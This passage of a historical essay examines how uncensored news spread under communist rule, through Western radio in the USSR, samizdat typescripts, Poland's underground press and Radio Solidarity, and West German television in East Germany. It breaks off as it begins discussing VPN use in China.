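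Party members listened about as much as everyone else. Johnson writes that the party leaders Gheorghe Gheorghiu-Dej in Romania and Wojciech Jaruzelski in Poland read transcripts of the broadcasts attentively, and Vasil Bilak, a hard-liner in the Czechoslovak leadership, said on the radio in November 1989 that he always listened to RFE.

*Who Were the Listeners and What Did They Hear?* (Parta, 2007) reports that among travellers interviewed in 1985 who listened to the broadcasts, 77 percent wanted the latest news, 70 percent wanted information they could not get at home, and 39 percent were checking what Soviet media had told them. Only 20 percent mentioned entertainment, compared with about 69 percent who cited music and entertainment in the Academy of Sciences survey. The travellers were older than the survey's respondents and may also have preferred to sound serious. In the mid-1970s, six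 in ten Radio Liberty listeners tuned in to its readings of samizdat.

In the Soviet survey, which included people who never listened to Western radio, 37 percent of respondents trusted it completely or partly and 32 percent did not. Parta's unit scored each station's credibility by subtracting the share of listeners who found it unreliable from the share who found it credible. In 1987 the BBC scored 56, Deutsche Welle 45, Radio Liberty 38 and the Voice of America 33. Listeners trusted the BBC more than Radio Liberty but thought Radio Liberty's programmes more relevant to their lives.

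For a broadcast to become shared knowledge, listeners had to talk about it, and the evidence that they did is indirect. In 1984 Parta's unit published a study of more than 3,000 travellers, sorted by their answers to five questions about civil liberties. The most liberal group was about an eighth of the urban population. Almost 80 percent of them listened to Western radio, and they also relied on word of mouth for news more than any other group did. Parta infers that listeners passed on what they heard to many people who never tuned in. That is likely, but the figures show only that the same people used both sources. They may have heard about Afghanistan on Western radio and about meat shortages from their neighbours. People with liberal views would also have confided mostly in each other, so much of the talk may have reached people who had already heard the news.

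Even talkative listeners had little idea how large the audience was. If a quarter of adults listened each week and listeners were spread evenly, there would be about a 76 percent chance that at least one of any five workmates had listened that week. Soviet sociologists were in a position to know the size of the audience, so the state had a fair estimate of it, but published Soviet studies of the media left out Western radio.

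Some people drew comfort from a station they could not hear. *Cold War Broadcasting Impact*, a Hoover Institution report on a 2004 conference, includes a story from the broadcaster Mark Pomar about a man in Kazan, the capital of the Tatar republic. Jamming had always prevented the man from hearing Radio Liberty's Tatar service, but he told Pomar that its existence had shown him that the West knew his people were there.

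### August 1991

On 19 August 1991 hard-line officials tried to depose Gorbachev, whom they held at his dacha in Crimea. As troops entered Moscow, state television showed *Swan Lake* (Maynes 2021, *In 1991, Soviet Citizens Saw Swans On The TV*). Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, led the opposition from the parliament building, known as the White House. Two Radio Liberty reporters on its eleventh floor phoned their reports to the station in Munich, which broadcast them to the whole country without jamming. Yeltsin's call for a general strike was on the air within minutes. Gorbachev later said he had followed events on Radio Liberty, the BBC and the Voice of America.

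Three weeks afterwards the Moscow polling firm Vox Populi asked 1,000 people what they had listened to. Thirty-nine percent had heard foreign radio during the crisis. Thirty percent had heard Radio Liberty, 18 percent the BBC and 15 percent the Voice of America. In a telephone survey of 704 members of the Moscow elite, an average of 43 percent listened to Radio Liberty, with 28 percent among high officials and 70 percent among people who worked in the media and culture. Surveys in other cities found that 38 percent of people in Riga, 24 percent in Kiev and 17 percent in Tallinn listened to its Russian service.

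These were the first audience figures for a crisis that pollsters could gather inside the country within weeks of the event. The coup had failed by the time they asked, and some people may have claimed to have listened because it reflected well on them. Yeltsin told Radio Liberty on 24 August that almost every family in Russia listened to it, but most Muscovites had not heard it that week. They also had other sources of uncensored news, since the Soviet press had been growing freer for several years.

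Some listeners took the broadcasts to people who had missed them. *Report from Moscow* (Elliot 1991) describes how Sergei Markov, a young politics professor, recorded Radio Liberty's broadcast of Yeltsin's first decree against the coup and took it to the local council in Dubna. At the White House, according to Parta's *August 1991* (2007), people posted typewritten bulletins headed "Radio Liberty Informs" on walls around the barricades. Like the words chalked at the factory gate, the bulletins let each reader see who else was reading. But the people at the barricades had already come out, so the bulletins can't have been what brought them there.

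## Soviet samizdat and the Polish underground press

The typed bulletins on the walls around the Moscow barricades came at the end of a samizdat tradition that began in the 1950s, mostly with banned poems. The journalist Frida Vigdorova secretly took notes at the poet Joseph Brodsky's 1964 trial for "social parasitism" and circulated them. Two years later the writers Andrei Sinyavsky and Yuli Daniel went to labour camps for satires they had published abroad. Alexander Ginzburg compiled a *White Book* about their trial, and in 1968 a court sent him to a camp too. Brown (2017), in *Underground News in the USSR*, traces samizdat's political turn to these trials, which gave people new documents to copy and new prisoners to write about.

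The word "samizdat" joins the Russian for "self" to a short form of "publishing house". University of Toronto Libraries' *About Samizdat*, an introduction by the literary scholar Ann Komaromi, includes a definition by the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, who said that he wrote, edited, censored, published and distributed his work himself, and went to jail for it himself.

### How a typescript spread

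Samizdat typists stacked thin sheets of paper with carbon paper between them and typed through the whole pile. The editors of *A Chronicle of Current Events*, the best-known samizdat periodical, made one top copy and five carbons this way, then gave each copy to someone they trusted to retype it the same way, according to *The "Chronicle" in Russian*, a page on a website about the periodical. Some people made eight to ten copies at a time on very thin paper, according to Gulag History, an online exhibition about the Soviet camps. Komaromi told Kristen Alfaro in an interview that authors and editors sometimes paid typists, most of them women, to make exact copies. Other people retyped a text because they liked it and wanted to share it with friends.

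Suppose each typing makes six copies. The total then depends on how many recipients sit down and type.

| Round of typing | Copies if every recipient retypes | Copies if half do |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 6 |
| Second | 36 | 18 |
| Third | 216 | 54 |
| All three | 258 | 78 |

If each typing makes six copies and fewer than one recipient in six retypes the text, each round makes fewer copies than the one before and the text eventually stops spreading. If one in ten retypes it, the total averages only about 15 copies, including the first six. A text therefore spread widely only if a fair number of its readers cared enough to spend several evenings typing it. It also spread slowly. If a round took two weeks, people who received a third-round copy were reading news at least six weeks old.

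Each handover also risked putting a copy in the hands of an informer. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk was 1 percent each time. The chance of avoiding informers entirely would be about 37 percent over 100 handovers (0.99¹⁰⁰) and about 7 percent over the roughly 258 handovers needed for the 258 copies in the table. This calculation treats informers as randomly distributed, but people gave copies to friends they had reason to trust, and the KGB presumably concentrated its informers around known dissidents. Still, the more widely a text circulated, the more likely it was that the police had a copy.

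Getting a copy did not tell the police who had written it. An informer could usually name only the person who gave it to her and the people she gave it to, so the police had to work back one person at a time. If each person they questioned had an even chance of naming her supplier, they would trace a third-round copy back to the editor only one time in eight. The *Chronicle* asked readers never to try to trace the chain themselves.

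According to a Gulag History exhibition caption, the KGB registered the larger typewriters, so dissidents used portable ones. People often make the broader claim that the Soviet state registered every typewriter, so that the KGB could match any page to a machine and its owner. A caption is thin evidence for a regulation, but it fits the way people worked, since dissidents would have gained nothing by choosing portables if the KGB had records of all of those too. Even a complete register would have had limits, because a typeface identifies only the last machine used to copy a text. Police might have traced a third-round copy to its typist, but not to the editor's typewriter.

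Retyping also changed the texts. In Komaromi's most striking example, Jewish readers circulated Leon Uris's *Exodus*, a novel about the founding of Israel, in several Russian versions, some a fraction of the original length. Readers of Russian literature were much more careful, correcting mistakes in the typescript of Mikhail Bulgakov's *The Master and Margarita* and restoring passages that the censors had cut from the official edition. In both cases, readers in different cities could not be sure they had read the same text.

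### *A Chronicle of Current Events*

The poet and translator Natalya Gorbanevskaya edited the first issue of the *Chronicle*, dated 30 April 1968. The United Nations had declared 1968 a human rights year, and she put that on the title page. The issue dealt mostly with the trial of Ginzburg and three others. Later issues covered labour camps, the confinement of dissidents in psychiatric hospitals, religious persecution, and the Crimean Tatars' campaign to return to the homeland from which Stalin had deported them. They also listed new samizdat, so a reader in one city could learn what people were reading in another.

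The *Chronicle*'s editors wanted reports that were short, accurate and unemotional. John Crowfoot, who collects English translations of the *Chronicle*, attributes this partly to the scientists among them, who avoided pathos even when the subject was tragic. The style also had a practical use, because the editors could not print their names or an address and readers could judge them only by their record. They corrected mistakes in later issues, partly to avoid giving the Soviet press a chance to call them dishonest. Martin Dewhirst, a Glasgow lecturer who prepared samizdat for Radio Liberty during his holidays, told Brown that the *Chronicle* contained very few factual mistakes.

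Corrections worked less well in a typed periodical than in a newspaper. A correction spread only as far as people kept retyping the periodical, so someone whose friend stopped after one issue might never learn that it had a name wrong. The editors therefore also asked readers to retype carefully, because a mistake in a date or a prisoner's name would pass into every copy made from theirs.

News reached the editors along the same chain in reverse. A reader who knew of an arrest told the person who had given her the *Chronicle*, who told the person before him, until the report reached someone who knew the editors. Readers did not need the editors' address, so they could not reveal it if arrested. The editors also had direct contacts among Lithuanian dissidents, unregistered Baptists and others. By the late 1970s they covered many more regions and groups than in 1969. Ludmilla Alexeyeva, a dissident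 who became the movement's historian, credited the *Chronicle* with first linking the movement's scattered sections.

Secrecy about the *Chronicle* held even among friends. Vera Chalidze, a young Muscovite who retyped it, knew Gorbanevskaya personally but did not know that she edited it. This protected both women, and meant that two admirers of the bulletin could talk for years without either learning how much the other knew.

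The KGB arrested Gorbanevskaya in December 1969. Doctors declared her mentally unfit to stand trial, and the authorities held her in psychiatric institutions, including a prison hospital in Kazan. Others took over editing the Chronicle of Current Events. In June 1972 the KGB arrested two more contributors, Pyotr Yakir and Viktor Krasin. According to Dewhirst, the two men broke down under the threat of execution, which almost ended the dissident movement. The KGB also threatened to arrest any new editor, and issues 28 to 30, from late 1972 and 1973, did not appear until May 1974.

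Then three of the editors, Sergei Kovalev, Tatyana Velikanova and Tatyana Khodorovich, gave up their anonymity at a press conference, where they handed issues to foreign reporters. Kovalev was arrested in 1975 and sentenced to seven years in a labour camp. Khodorovich left the country, and Velikanova received five years in a camp and five in exile after her arrest in 1979. The KGB seized issue 59 in 1980, while the editors were finishing it. Issue 64, dated 30 June 1982, was the last that readers saw. In November 1983 the police arrested Yury Shikhanovich, the last editor.

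The KGB ended the *Chronicle of Current Events* after fifteen years by repeatedly arresting the few people who could gather and check reports. New issues depended on them, so the police never needed to find most of the typists. A great many people made copies, and any of them could stop without much harm.

### Texts that went abroad and came back

A Soviet author could also have a text published abroad and hope that travellers would smuggle copies home. This was called tamizdat, from the Russian word for "there". Russian emigrants ran presses and journals in Paris, Frankfurt and New York. The Herzen Foundation, founded in Amsterdam in 1969, and Ardis, founded in Michigan in 1971, also published uncensored Soviet writing. A printed book kept the author's words exactly and could pass through many hands without anyone retyping it, but someone had to get it past customs. An author whom the KGB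 identified could also be imprisoned for publishing abroad, as Sinyavsky and Daniel had been. After Alexander Solzhenitsyn's *The Gulag Archipelago*, a history of the camps, first came out in France in 1973, the government stripped him of his citizenship and expelled him.

In 1968 the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had helped build the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote an essay calling for cooperation with the United States. A *New York Times* correspondent refused a typescript of it because he suspected a forgery. The historian Andrei Amalrik gave another to a Dutch reporter, whose paper printed it early in July. Hardly anyone noticed until the *New York Times* published the essay on 22 July and made Sakharov famous. Corti recounts the episode in *The Year 1968 in the History of Samizdat*. The main weakness of an anonymous or unknown typescript, as the episode shows, was that its first foreign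 reader could not tell it from a police trap.

Radio Liberty set up a unit in Munich that year to collect and check samizdat. Peter Dornan, who ran it, wanted his staff to verify and annotate every document before anyone used it. They could check names and events against Soviet newspapers, monitored broadcasts and a card index of officials. Dornan kept cards that linked investigators, judges and camp guards to the people they had persecuted. The unit had selected about 3,000 documents for broadcasting by the end of 1971 and issued more than 6,500 before it closed in 1992. It concentrated on trials, searches, prisoners' appeals and political essays, and left most literature to the émigré presses.

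Historians disagree about how the documents got to Munich. Friederike Kind-Kovács has written that the station built an illegal network with agents on both sides of the border. Mario Corti, who edited documents for the station's samizdat unit, denies this. He says that emigrants, scholars and organisations such as Amnesty International sent them in, mostly as photocopies. He was in a position to know, but he also has a reason to defend his former colleagues, and his denial covers only the samizdat unit. Others certainly carried typescripts across the border. Copies of the *Chronicle* travelled in diplomatic mail and press pouches and received priority in Munich.

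From the autumn of 1968 Radio Liberty read samizdat documents on the air, in full and word for word. It had several million listeners a week in the 1970s despite the jamming, and Corti concludes that more people in the Soviet Union heard samizdat than read it. Making a million typed copies of a document would take eight rounds of typing even if every recipient retyped it, and twelve if half did. Listening was also safer, because it left no forbidden paper in the flat.

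The Soviet media had long dismissed Radio Liberty as a nest of traitors in foreign pay. That was harder to maintain when an announcer read a letter by a named Soviet citizen who still lived in Moscow and might go to prison for it. The Soviet press responded by claiming that Radio Liberty wrote the letters itself. In 1973 the magazine *Ogonyok* attributed to the station a political programme that the Herzen Foundation had published three years earlier and whose authors were living in the Soviet Union. Corti thinks, though he cites no survey, that such claims convinced more Soviet sympathisers in the West than Soviet readers.

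### Who was reached

Nobody knows how many people read samizdat. Paper copies circulated almost entirely among educated people in Moscow and other large cities, according to Corti, and even there some people had no supplier. One young Moscow teacher who emigrated in 1975 said he listened to Western stations with special interest because samizdat never seemed to reach him. Alexander Suetnov, an expert on the independent press, recalled that in the seventies people learned from foreign radio or court cases that samizdat existed.

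Some groups outside those circles had their own press. Catholics in Lithuania produced a *Chronicle* from 1971 to 1989, longer than the Moscow editors managed, and Baptists and Crimean Tatars circulated appeals. These groups had parishes, families and a common history, so a reader could guess fairly well who else had seen an issue and what they thought of it. Someone reading a typescript passed between friends in Moscow had much less basis for such a guess.

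Through samizdat, people could learn what had happened and that others objected. After the trial of Ginzburg and his friends, at least 700 people signed petitions in their defence, many of which then circulated in typescript. A signature is a much stronger visible response than a chalked V because it carries a name. A reader who found a colleague's name learned that someone she knew objected, which she could not have learned from an anonymous leaflet. But the second issue of the *Chronicle* also listed what the authorities had done to the signatories. Some had lost their jobs, and others their university places or party membership, so readers also learned how they might be punished for speaking out.

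In August 1968, months after the petitions, eight people sat down in Red Square to protest against the invasion of Czechoslovakia. KGB men reached them within minutes, and a court sent two of them to labour camps and three into exile. The contrast with the 700 signatures on the petitions suggests that people who knew one another's views, and even names, were still far from sure that enough others would join them in a protest. The comparison is limited, because the eight had not publicly called a demonstration and the penalty was worse than for signing.

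Samizdat authors complained about how few people they reached. In an anonymous 1982 essay on the Polish opposition, Abram Fet accused Soviet dissidents of "legalistic squabbling" because they kept asking officials to obey laws that nobody meant to apply. Fet was a mathematician in Novosibirsk who had lost his post in 1968 for signing a letter in defence of Ginzburg. The editors of the samizdat journal *Varianty* wanted the movement to turn to the "lower strata" with concrete social programmes. Most workers had grievances about pay, food and housing, while much of the *Chronicle* concerned trials.

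Another samizdat document describes strikes in 1981 and 1982 at a bus factory in Pavlovo, in the Gorky region. At secret meetings, workers repeated the slogan that if management raised output norms, "we'll do the same as in Poland". They evidently expected one another to know what had happened in Poland. They could have learned it from foreign radio or, in a hostile version, from the Soviet press. Nothing in the account suggests that they learned it from typescripts.

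The evidence suggests that samizdat gave a few thousand people, perhaps more, detailed and reliable knowledge that they shared with friends, and that it helped separate movements find one another. Radio Liberty told millions that such people existed. But neither seems to have given an ordinary listener in a provincial town good reason to think her neighbours agreed with Sakharov, or a safe way to find out whether they did.

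### The printing press returns in Poland

In 1976 the Polish government put down strikes over food prices, and a group of intellectuals formed the Workers' Defence Committee to help workers who had lost their jobs or gone to prison. Over the next few years its members and others built an underground press that soon outgrew typewriters. The standard account of its methods comes from Mirosław Chojecki, one of the press's founders, whom Wciślik (2017) quotes at length in *The Rubber Waistband and the Resistor*.

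The printers stretched canvas across a frame, coated the canvas with a light-sensitive emulsion and shone light onto it through a transparent slide of the page. The emulsion hardened where light reached it but stayed soft behind the letters, where it washed out and let ink pass. One person ran the ink roller, another lifted the frame, and a third pulled out the printed sheet. When somebody failed to turn up one day, another printer persuaded a colleague to give up the elastic from her underwear, tied it to the chandelier and let it pull the frame up. Later versions, with the elastic fixed to the base, needed only one operator, and the best could print about 1,500 copies an hour. A typist making six copies at a time would have to type the same page 250 times to produce as many.

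Chojecki tells the story to explain how people with homemade tools brought down communism. Piotr Wciślik, a historian of the underground press, thinks the story is partly a myth. The printers were already using offset machines and other professional equipment before 1980, much of it from Western trade unions, Polish emigrants and other sympathisers. The Polish underground press relied on outside help in a way that Soviet typists did not, because printing thousands of good copies required ink, spare parts and regular deliveries, while a typist needed paper, carbons and a portable machine.

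As with the factory leaflets, readers of a clean printed booklet could infer that many copies existed. FEE's *Real Heroes*, an American article citing the *New York Times*, reports that in late 1986 seven illicit publishers were bringing out about 200 books a year in editions of up to 10,000. If every edition had reached 10,000 copies, the total would have been about two million volumes a year for some 37 million people, but it was surely much lower.

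When shipyard workers in Gdańsk went on strike in August 1980, the government cut the telephone lines between the coast and the rest of the country. News of the strikes and the workers' demands still spread through underground papers, gossip and Radio Free Europe. Drawing on the French researcher Jacques Sémelin, the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict's *Freedom Over the Airwaves* (2015) describes a loop in which opposition groups in Poland and Czechoslovakia passed information to Western stations, which broadcast it back. But workers in Szczecin, unlike those in Gdańsk, were nervous about contact with Western media.

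Émigré editors also passed texts from the underground press to foreign broadcasters and journals. An editor of *Aneks*, a Polish journal in London, recalls in Eurozine's *The circle of hope* that articles and books often arrived from Poland with a note asking him to send them on to Radio Free Europe, the Paris monthly *Kultura* or Russian journals. In the late 1980s, Fighting Solidarity, a radical group from Wrocław, smuggled Polish underground publications into the Soviet republics. Pawnik writes in *How Wrocław brought to life the most radical opposition movement* that the group wanted its papers to build a sense of community as well as break the state's monopoly on information.

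The strikes of 1980 led to Solidarity, a legal trade union that soon had millions of members. Its open membership mattered as much as the printing, because Poles already knew how many of their colleagues had joined when General Wojciech Jaruzelski imposed martial law on 13 December 1981 and interned the union's leaders. People who read illegal papers in 1982 therefore knew that many of their co-workers disliked the government, but had to guess whether those co-workers were still willing to show it.

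### Lights in Warsaw

In the small Polish town of Świdnik, from 5 February 1982, residents went for a stroll every evening when the television news began. Some left their switched-off sets in the window, facing the street, and a few took them along in prams and wheelbarrows, according to *Strollers and Tanks* (2012), a book extract on the blog Dialogic. Nobody would have seen a boycott by people who stayed at home with their sets off, but walking together let residents see how many others were taking part.

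Zbigniew Romaszewski, a physicist with a doctorate in microwaves, had escaped internment and was in hiding. Solidarity had earlier ordered a prototype transmitter so that factory committees could keep in touch during a general strike, and he and his colleagues spent several months improving it. On 12 April 1982 Marek Rasiński and Janusz Klekowski set it up on a Warsaw rooftop. At 9 p.m. listeners heard a flute play a song that Poles had sung under the Nazi occupation, followed by eight minutes of taped news. One item falsely reported that the police had beaten a student named Stanisław Matejczuk, whom state television later showed without visible injuries.

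The announcers also asked listeners to flash the lights in their flats to show how well they could hear the programme. According to Wciślik, three flashes meant good reception, two meant average and one meant poor. Rasiński and Klekowski saw lights flashing in the city centre. Encyklopedia Solidarności's *Kalendarium kwiecień 1982*, a Polish chronology, also records that people switched their lights off two or three times, as the programme had asked.

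Zofia Romaszewska, Zbigniew's wife and the station's first woman announcer, gave a different account to an American visitor, Lawrence Reed, in 1986. In the version published by FEE, an American free-market foundation, the station asked people to blink their lights if they believed in freedom for Poland, and all of Warsaw blinked for hours. A reception test is unlikely to have lasted that long. She may have been describing another evening, since the station repeated the request in later years, or Reed may have remembered the story as grander than it was. The reception test is the better-supported account of the first broadcast.

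The two versions would have told a household different things. In a reception test, a family that saw lights flash three times in 40 of the 100 flats opposite would have learned that at least 40 households were tuned to an illegal station, could hear it clearly and were willing to reply. If the request was about freedom, the family would also have learned that those households wanted people to know their views. In practice the difference was probably small, because few supporters of the government would have helped an underground station test its transmitter.

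The lights were better evidence than chalked V's, because a family could flash only its own lamps. The households all flashed within a few minutes of each other, so each could see others and knew that they could see it. The police could see the lights too, but nobody could easily prove why a light had gone off three times, and there were too many windows to investigate. Martial law banned public gatherings, and a night curfew was in force until 30 April, so a window was one of the few places where people could reply.

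The family could learn nothing from dark windows, because those neighbours might have been asleep, afraid or without a suitable radio. Flashing a lamp, like making a stroke on the factory wall, did not commit anyone to strike. Workers in many Polish factories held short strikes against martial law on 13 April, the day after the broadcast, but an opposition committee had called a national day of protest, and eight minutes of radio in one city cannot have had much to do with strikes across the country.

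On New Year's Eve 1982, Radio Solidarity broadcast to the prison in Rakowiecka Street, where the Romaszewskis were awaiting trial. In Przystanek Historia's *Noworoczna niespodzianka*, Romaszewska recalls suddenly hearing her own recorded voice. When the programme ended, prisoners in all the cells banged on their doors and mess tins, showing one another that they had been listening. Henryk Wujec, a former member of the Workers' Defence Committee who was there, understood little of the broadcast but could hear the whole building responding.

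The Romaszewskis were in prison because a transmitter is much easier to find than a typewriter. The police could locate the signal in about two minutes, so a programme could last no more than ten. To announce programmes, the broadcasters handed out leaflets within range of the transmitter, so the police knew where to wait. Once the police found the frequency, they played loud music over it, which Varsovians called "Kiszczak's disco" after the interior minister. Papers Past's *Polish radio couple jailed*, a February 1983 newspaper report, reports that there were more than a dozen programmes between April and August 1982 and that the authorities usually jammed them.

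The police caught two operators in June, Romaszewska in July and her husband at the end of August. In February 1983 a military court sentenced Romaszewski to four and a half years, but he served less than two because of an amnesty. Others took over, as they had at the *Chronicle*, and groups in several cities ran stations with little coordination. Wciślik considers the radio less influential than the underground press, which could keep a thousand copies of a book in circulation for months after the printers had packed up.

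In 1985 the broadcasters began transmitting over state television. Around the parliamentary elections that October, captions such as "Solidarity is alive!" and "Boycott the elections!" appeared on screens during prime time in parts of Warsaw and some nearby towns. Other captions told viewers to turn on their radios. The underground speeches went out on the frequency that carried the television sound, so the government could not jam them without jamming its own programme. Jan Hanasz, an astronomer from Toruń who took part in similar broadcasts, received an 18-month suspended sentence.

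Viewers learned more about one another from a caption on state television than from a leaflet, because each knew that everyone nearby watching the same channel had seen the same words, including people who had never touched an underground paper. Viewers could not tell whether the caption had reached the whole city or a few blocks, but they could ask at work the next day without admitting to listening to anything illegal. Radio Solidarity made its last broadcast after the elections of June 1989, according to Majchrzak's *Solidarność na ekranach telewizorów*. Zbigniew Romaszewski won a seat in parliament in those elections.

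## West German television in East Germany and uncensored internet access in China

East Germans could watch uncensored television every evening because the two West German public broadcasters, ARD and ZDF, reached them in German. Watching was legal for everyone except soldiers and the police. After the government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, youth squads of the ruling Socialist Unity Party tore down hundreds of roof antennas that pointed west, but the raids were so unpopular that the party soon gave them up. By the 1980s almost every East German household owned a television, and between 85 and 90 percent of East Germans regularly watched the Western channels.

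Unlike readers of Soviet samizdat, East German viewers could get the news without danger and had good reason to think their neighbours had seen the same programme. If outside information alone weakens a dictatorship, it should have weakened East Germany's.

### The areas without reception

Hills and distance kept West German television out of most of the Dresden district, in the south-east, and parts of the north-east. Because reception depended on geography rather than politics, researchers could compare these places with the rest of the country, much as economists used sunspots to study the BBC in Italy.

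In *Opium for the Masses*, Kern and Hainmueller (2009) used surveys by the Central Institute for Youth Research, whose work the East German government had kept secret. Between November 1988 and February 1989, when hardly anyone expected the regime to fall, the institute questioned 3,564 people in eight districts, mostly teenagers and young adults. They filled in unmarked questionnaires in groups and dropped them into a sealed urn. Some probably still gave safe answers, but that would distort the comparison only if Dresdeners were more or less cautious than the other respondents.

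| How often they watched West German television | Dresden district | Seven other districts |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 5% | 65% |
| Several times a week | 9% | 26% |
| Once a week or less | 16% | 5% |
| Never | 64% | 2% |
| No answer | 6% | 1% |

Viewers and non-viewers gave almost the same answers about the regime. But people who disliked the regime may have been keener to tune in, as with the BBC's wartime audience, and this could have hidden an effect. Kern and Hainmueller therefore compared everyone in the Dresden district with everyone elsewhere, whether or not they watched. Among those who answered, about 32 percent of Dresdeners watched at least occasionally, against 98 percent of the others, so roughly two-thirds of young people watched if they had reception and not otherwise. If average support for the regime were 0.14 points higher outside Dresden, and the whole difference came from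 those two-thirds, television would have raised their support by about 0.21 points (0.14 ÷ 0.66).

In Kern and Hainmueller's study, East Germans rated three statements from 1 (fully disagree) to 4 (fully agree): that they were convinced of the Marxist-Leninist worldview, that they felt closely attached to East Germany, and that the exercise of political power matched their views. After controls for age, sex and parents' occupations, West German television raised agreement by 0.19 to 0.26 points. Kern and Hainmueller describe this as an increase of 11 to 15 percent, but relative to the average answers, which lay between 2.7 and 3.0, it is about 7 to 9 percent. The effect is modest, but most scholars of democratization had assumed it would go in the opposite direction.

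The estimate depends on the assumption that Dresden did not differ from the other districts in any other way that mattered. Kern and Hainmueller found that it was similar in housing, pollution, crime and the mix of jobs, and had voted much like the others in the fairly free elections of 1946, before television arrived. East Germans moved to another county about once in a lifetime, so few people can have left Dresden to watch Western television. A 1984 survey gave similar results, and so did a comparison that replaced the Dresdeners with 167 people from Greifswald, a north-eastern town with poor reception. Still, the main comparison is between one region and seven others, and Dresden may have differed in ways these statistics do not measure.

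Dresdeners also knew that nearly everyone else in East Germany could watch Western films and football, and they may have resented the government for leaving them out. If so, the estimate partly measures their resentment rather than the contentment of viewers elsewhere. In a country where nobody could receive foreign television, its absence might not annoy anyone.

### Entertainment and exit visas

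Kern and Hainmueller think that West German television made life under communism more bearable because people mainly watched it for fun. East Germany had few restaurants, cinemas and clubs. Access to Western television raised satisfaction with leisure by about 0.40 points on a five-point scale. It also seems to have lowered attachment to West Germany by about 0.17 points, perhaps because viewers saw reports on unemployment and drug abuse there, but this estimate is not quite statistically significant. The institute put each of these questions to only about 1,100 people. Kern and Hainmueller claim only that everything people watched, taken together, raised support for the regime, not that the news programmes did.

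Applications to emigrate fit this account. Applying for an exit visa could cost people their jobs or lead to prosecution, so it was a riskier way to show discontent than answering a survey. In the Dresden district, counties without Western television reception averaged 6.0 new applications a year per 1,000 residents between 1985 and 1988, compared with 2.8 in counties with full or partial reception. But there were only 16 counties, and other factors clearly affected application rates too. In 1988 East Berlin, where everyone could watch Western television, had a rate of 11.8, about five times that of Schwerin, where people could also watch it.

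In the late 1980s, people in areas with poor reception began to put up illegal satellite dishes. When the postal authorities ordered the removal of a dish that served 4,000 households in Marienberg, residents protested and local party officials took their side. In Weissenberg, officials argued that residents had become "much more content" since they got Western television and had withdrawn all their applications to emigrate. These officials wanted to keep the dish, so they had reason to exaggerate, but they evidently expected the argument to persuade their superiors. In August 1988 the Politburo, the party's top body, lifted almost all restrictions on private dishes.

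Kern and Hainmueller compare the East German regime's new attitude to the bread and circuses of ancient Rome. South Korean dramas smuggled into North Korea might also entertain viewers more than anger them, although those viewers take a far greater risk.

### Television and the protests of 1989

The survey ended months before the demonstrations that brought down the regime. East German television first ignored the protests and then blamed them on a few thugs, while West German television showed them. Many scholars therefore believed that Western news had spread the protests from town to town.

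If pictures of successful protests encouraged people elsewhere to protest, protest should have spread faster in counties that received West German television. Kern's *Foreign Media and Protest Diffusion in Authoritarian Regimes* (2011) tested this by matching counties without West German television to similar counties that had it. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, according to *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011), a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage.

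Kern, Charles Crabtree and David Darmofal later ran a larger test, which they summarise in Good Authority's *How did West German TV affect East German protests?* (2015). They calculated the television signal in each county from the terrain and the position of the transmitters, and compiled a list of 2,734 protests between September 1989 and March 1990. They drew the list from police and secret police records and published histories rather than from news reports, which most studies use and which would have favoured places that Western journalists could reach. After controlling for more than 20 differences between counties, they again found no effect of television on protests. The result held when they looked for a stronger effect before the Wall opened and when they allowed protests to spread between neighbouring counties.

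Crabtree, Kern and Pfaff (2018), in *Mass media and the diffusion of collective action in authoritarian regimes*, found a similar result for the East German uprising of June 1953. Observers in East and West had attributed its rapid spread to RIAS, the American radio station in West Berlin. But protest was not more likely where the station's signal was stronger, and Crabtree and colleagues think social ties probably did more to spread it.

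Other evidence suggests that Western broadcasting did have an influence. *Television and protest in East Germany's revolution, 1989-1990* (Grdešić, 2014) followed newscasts and protests over time instead of comparing places. In the first phase of the revolution, West German coverage of protests was associated with an increase in protest. The coverage may have led viewers to join in, but a movement that was growing anyway would also have attracted more cameras. In his foreword to the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict's book on Western broadcasting, Adam Roberts cites testimony from people who took part in ending communist rule in Czechoslovakia, Poland and East Germany that Western radio and television had a significant influence. Participants can report what moved them, but they cannot know what they would have done without the broadcasts.

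The two kinds of evidence can both be right, because a comparison between places misses any influence that reached the whole country. Suppose 10 in every 100 towns would have protested without West German television, and 40 did with it. If people around Dresden heard the same news a day later from Western radio, relatives or colleagues, 40 in every 100 towns there would have protested too. The comparison would then show no effect, although television had quadrupled the number of towns that protested.

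Western television may also have had opposite effects that cancelled out. If Kern and Hainmueller are right, people without it were more dissatisfied before the revolution began. They may have needed less encouragement to protest than people who could watch it, who were less angry but better informed. Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern controlled for many causes of discontent, but those controls may not capture discontent caused by the lack of Western television itself.

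West German television could also have influenced East Germans indirectly, through their own government and its broadcasters. Grdešić found that East German newscasts reacted to West German ones. If West German reports forced East German state television to admit that there were protests, people in Dresden would have learned of them from their own government's channel.

On 9 November 1989, Günter Schabowski, speaking for the new party leadership at a live televised press conference, mistakenly announced that new travel rules would take effect at once. *Medialization in Opposing Systems* (2019) describes how a news agency then reported that East Germany was opening its border, and the West German late news followed that evening. Viewers now knew where to go and could expect that others had heard the same news. Thousands of East Berliners went to the crossing points that night, and the guards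 eventually opened them. But the announcement came from an East German official, and large crowds had already been demonstrating for weeks.

The strongest argument against giving television most of the credit is the timing. The introduction to Buhl's *Window to the West*, a study of television's role in the revolution, points out that East Germans had received Western news since the early 1970s but did not move decisively against the regime until late 1989. On this view, the news prepared people for change and sped up the revolution once it had started, but did not trigger it. Buhl himself gives the pictures from Leipzig a larger role because he thinks they turned a local hope into a national demand. Television had had no large protests to show for most of the preceding years.

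### Free access in Beijing

The Chinese government blocks many foreign websites with a filter called the Great Firewall, which the Ministry of Public Security has run since 2003. A few years ago people could get round it quite easily with a virtual private network (VPN), a service that encrypts a user's traffic and sends it through a server abroad. Good VPNs cost up to $25 a month and others were free, but only about 3 percent of Chinese internet users regularly bought one. People may have been afraid, unable to afford a VPN or uninterested in what it offered.

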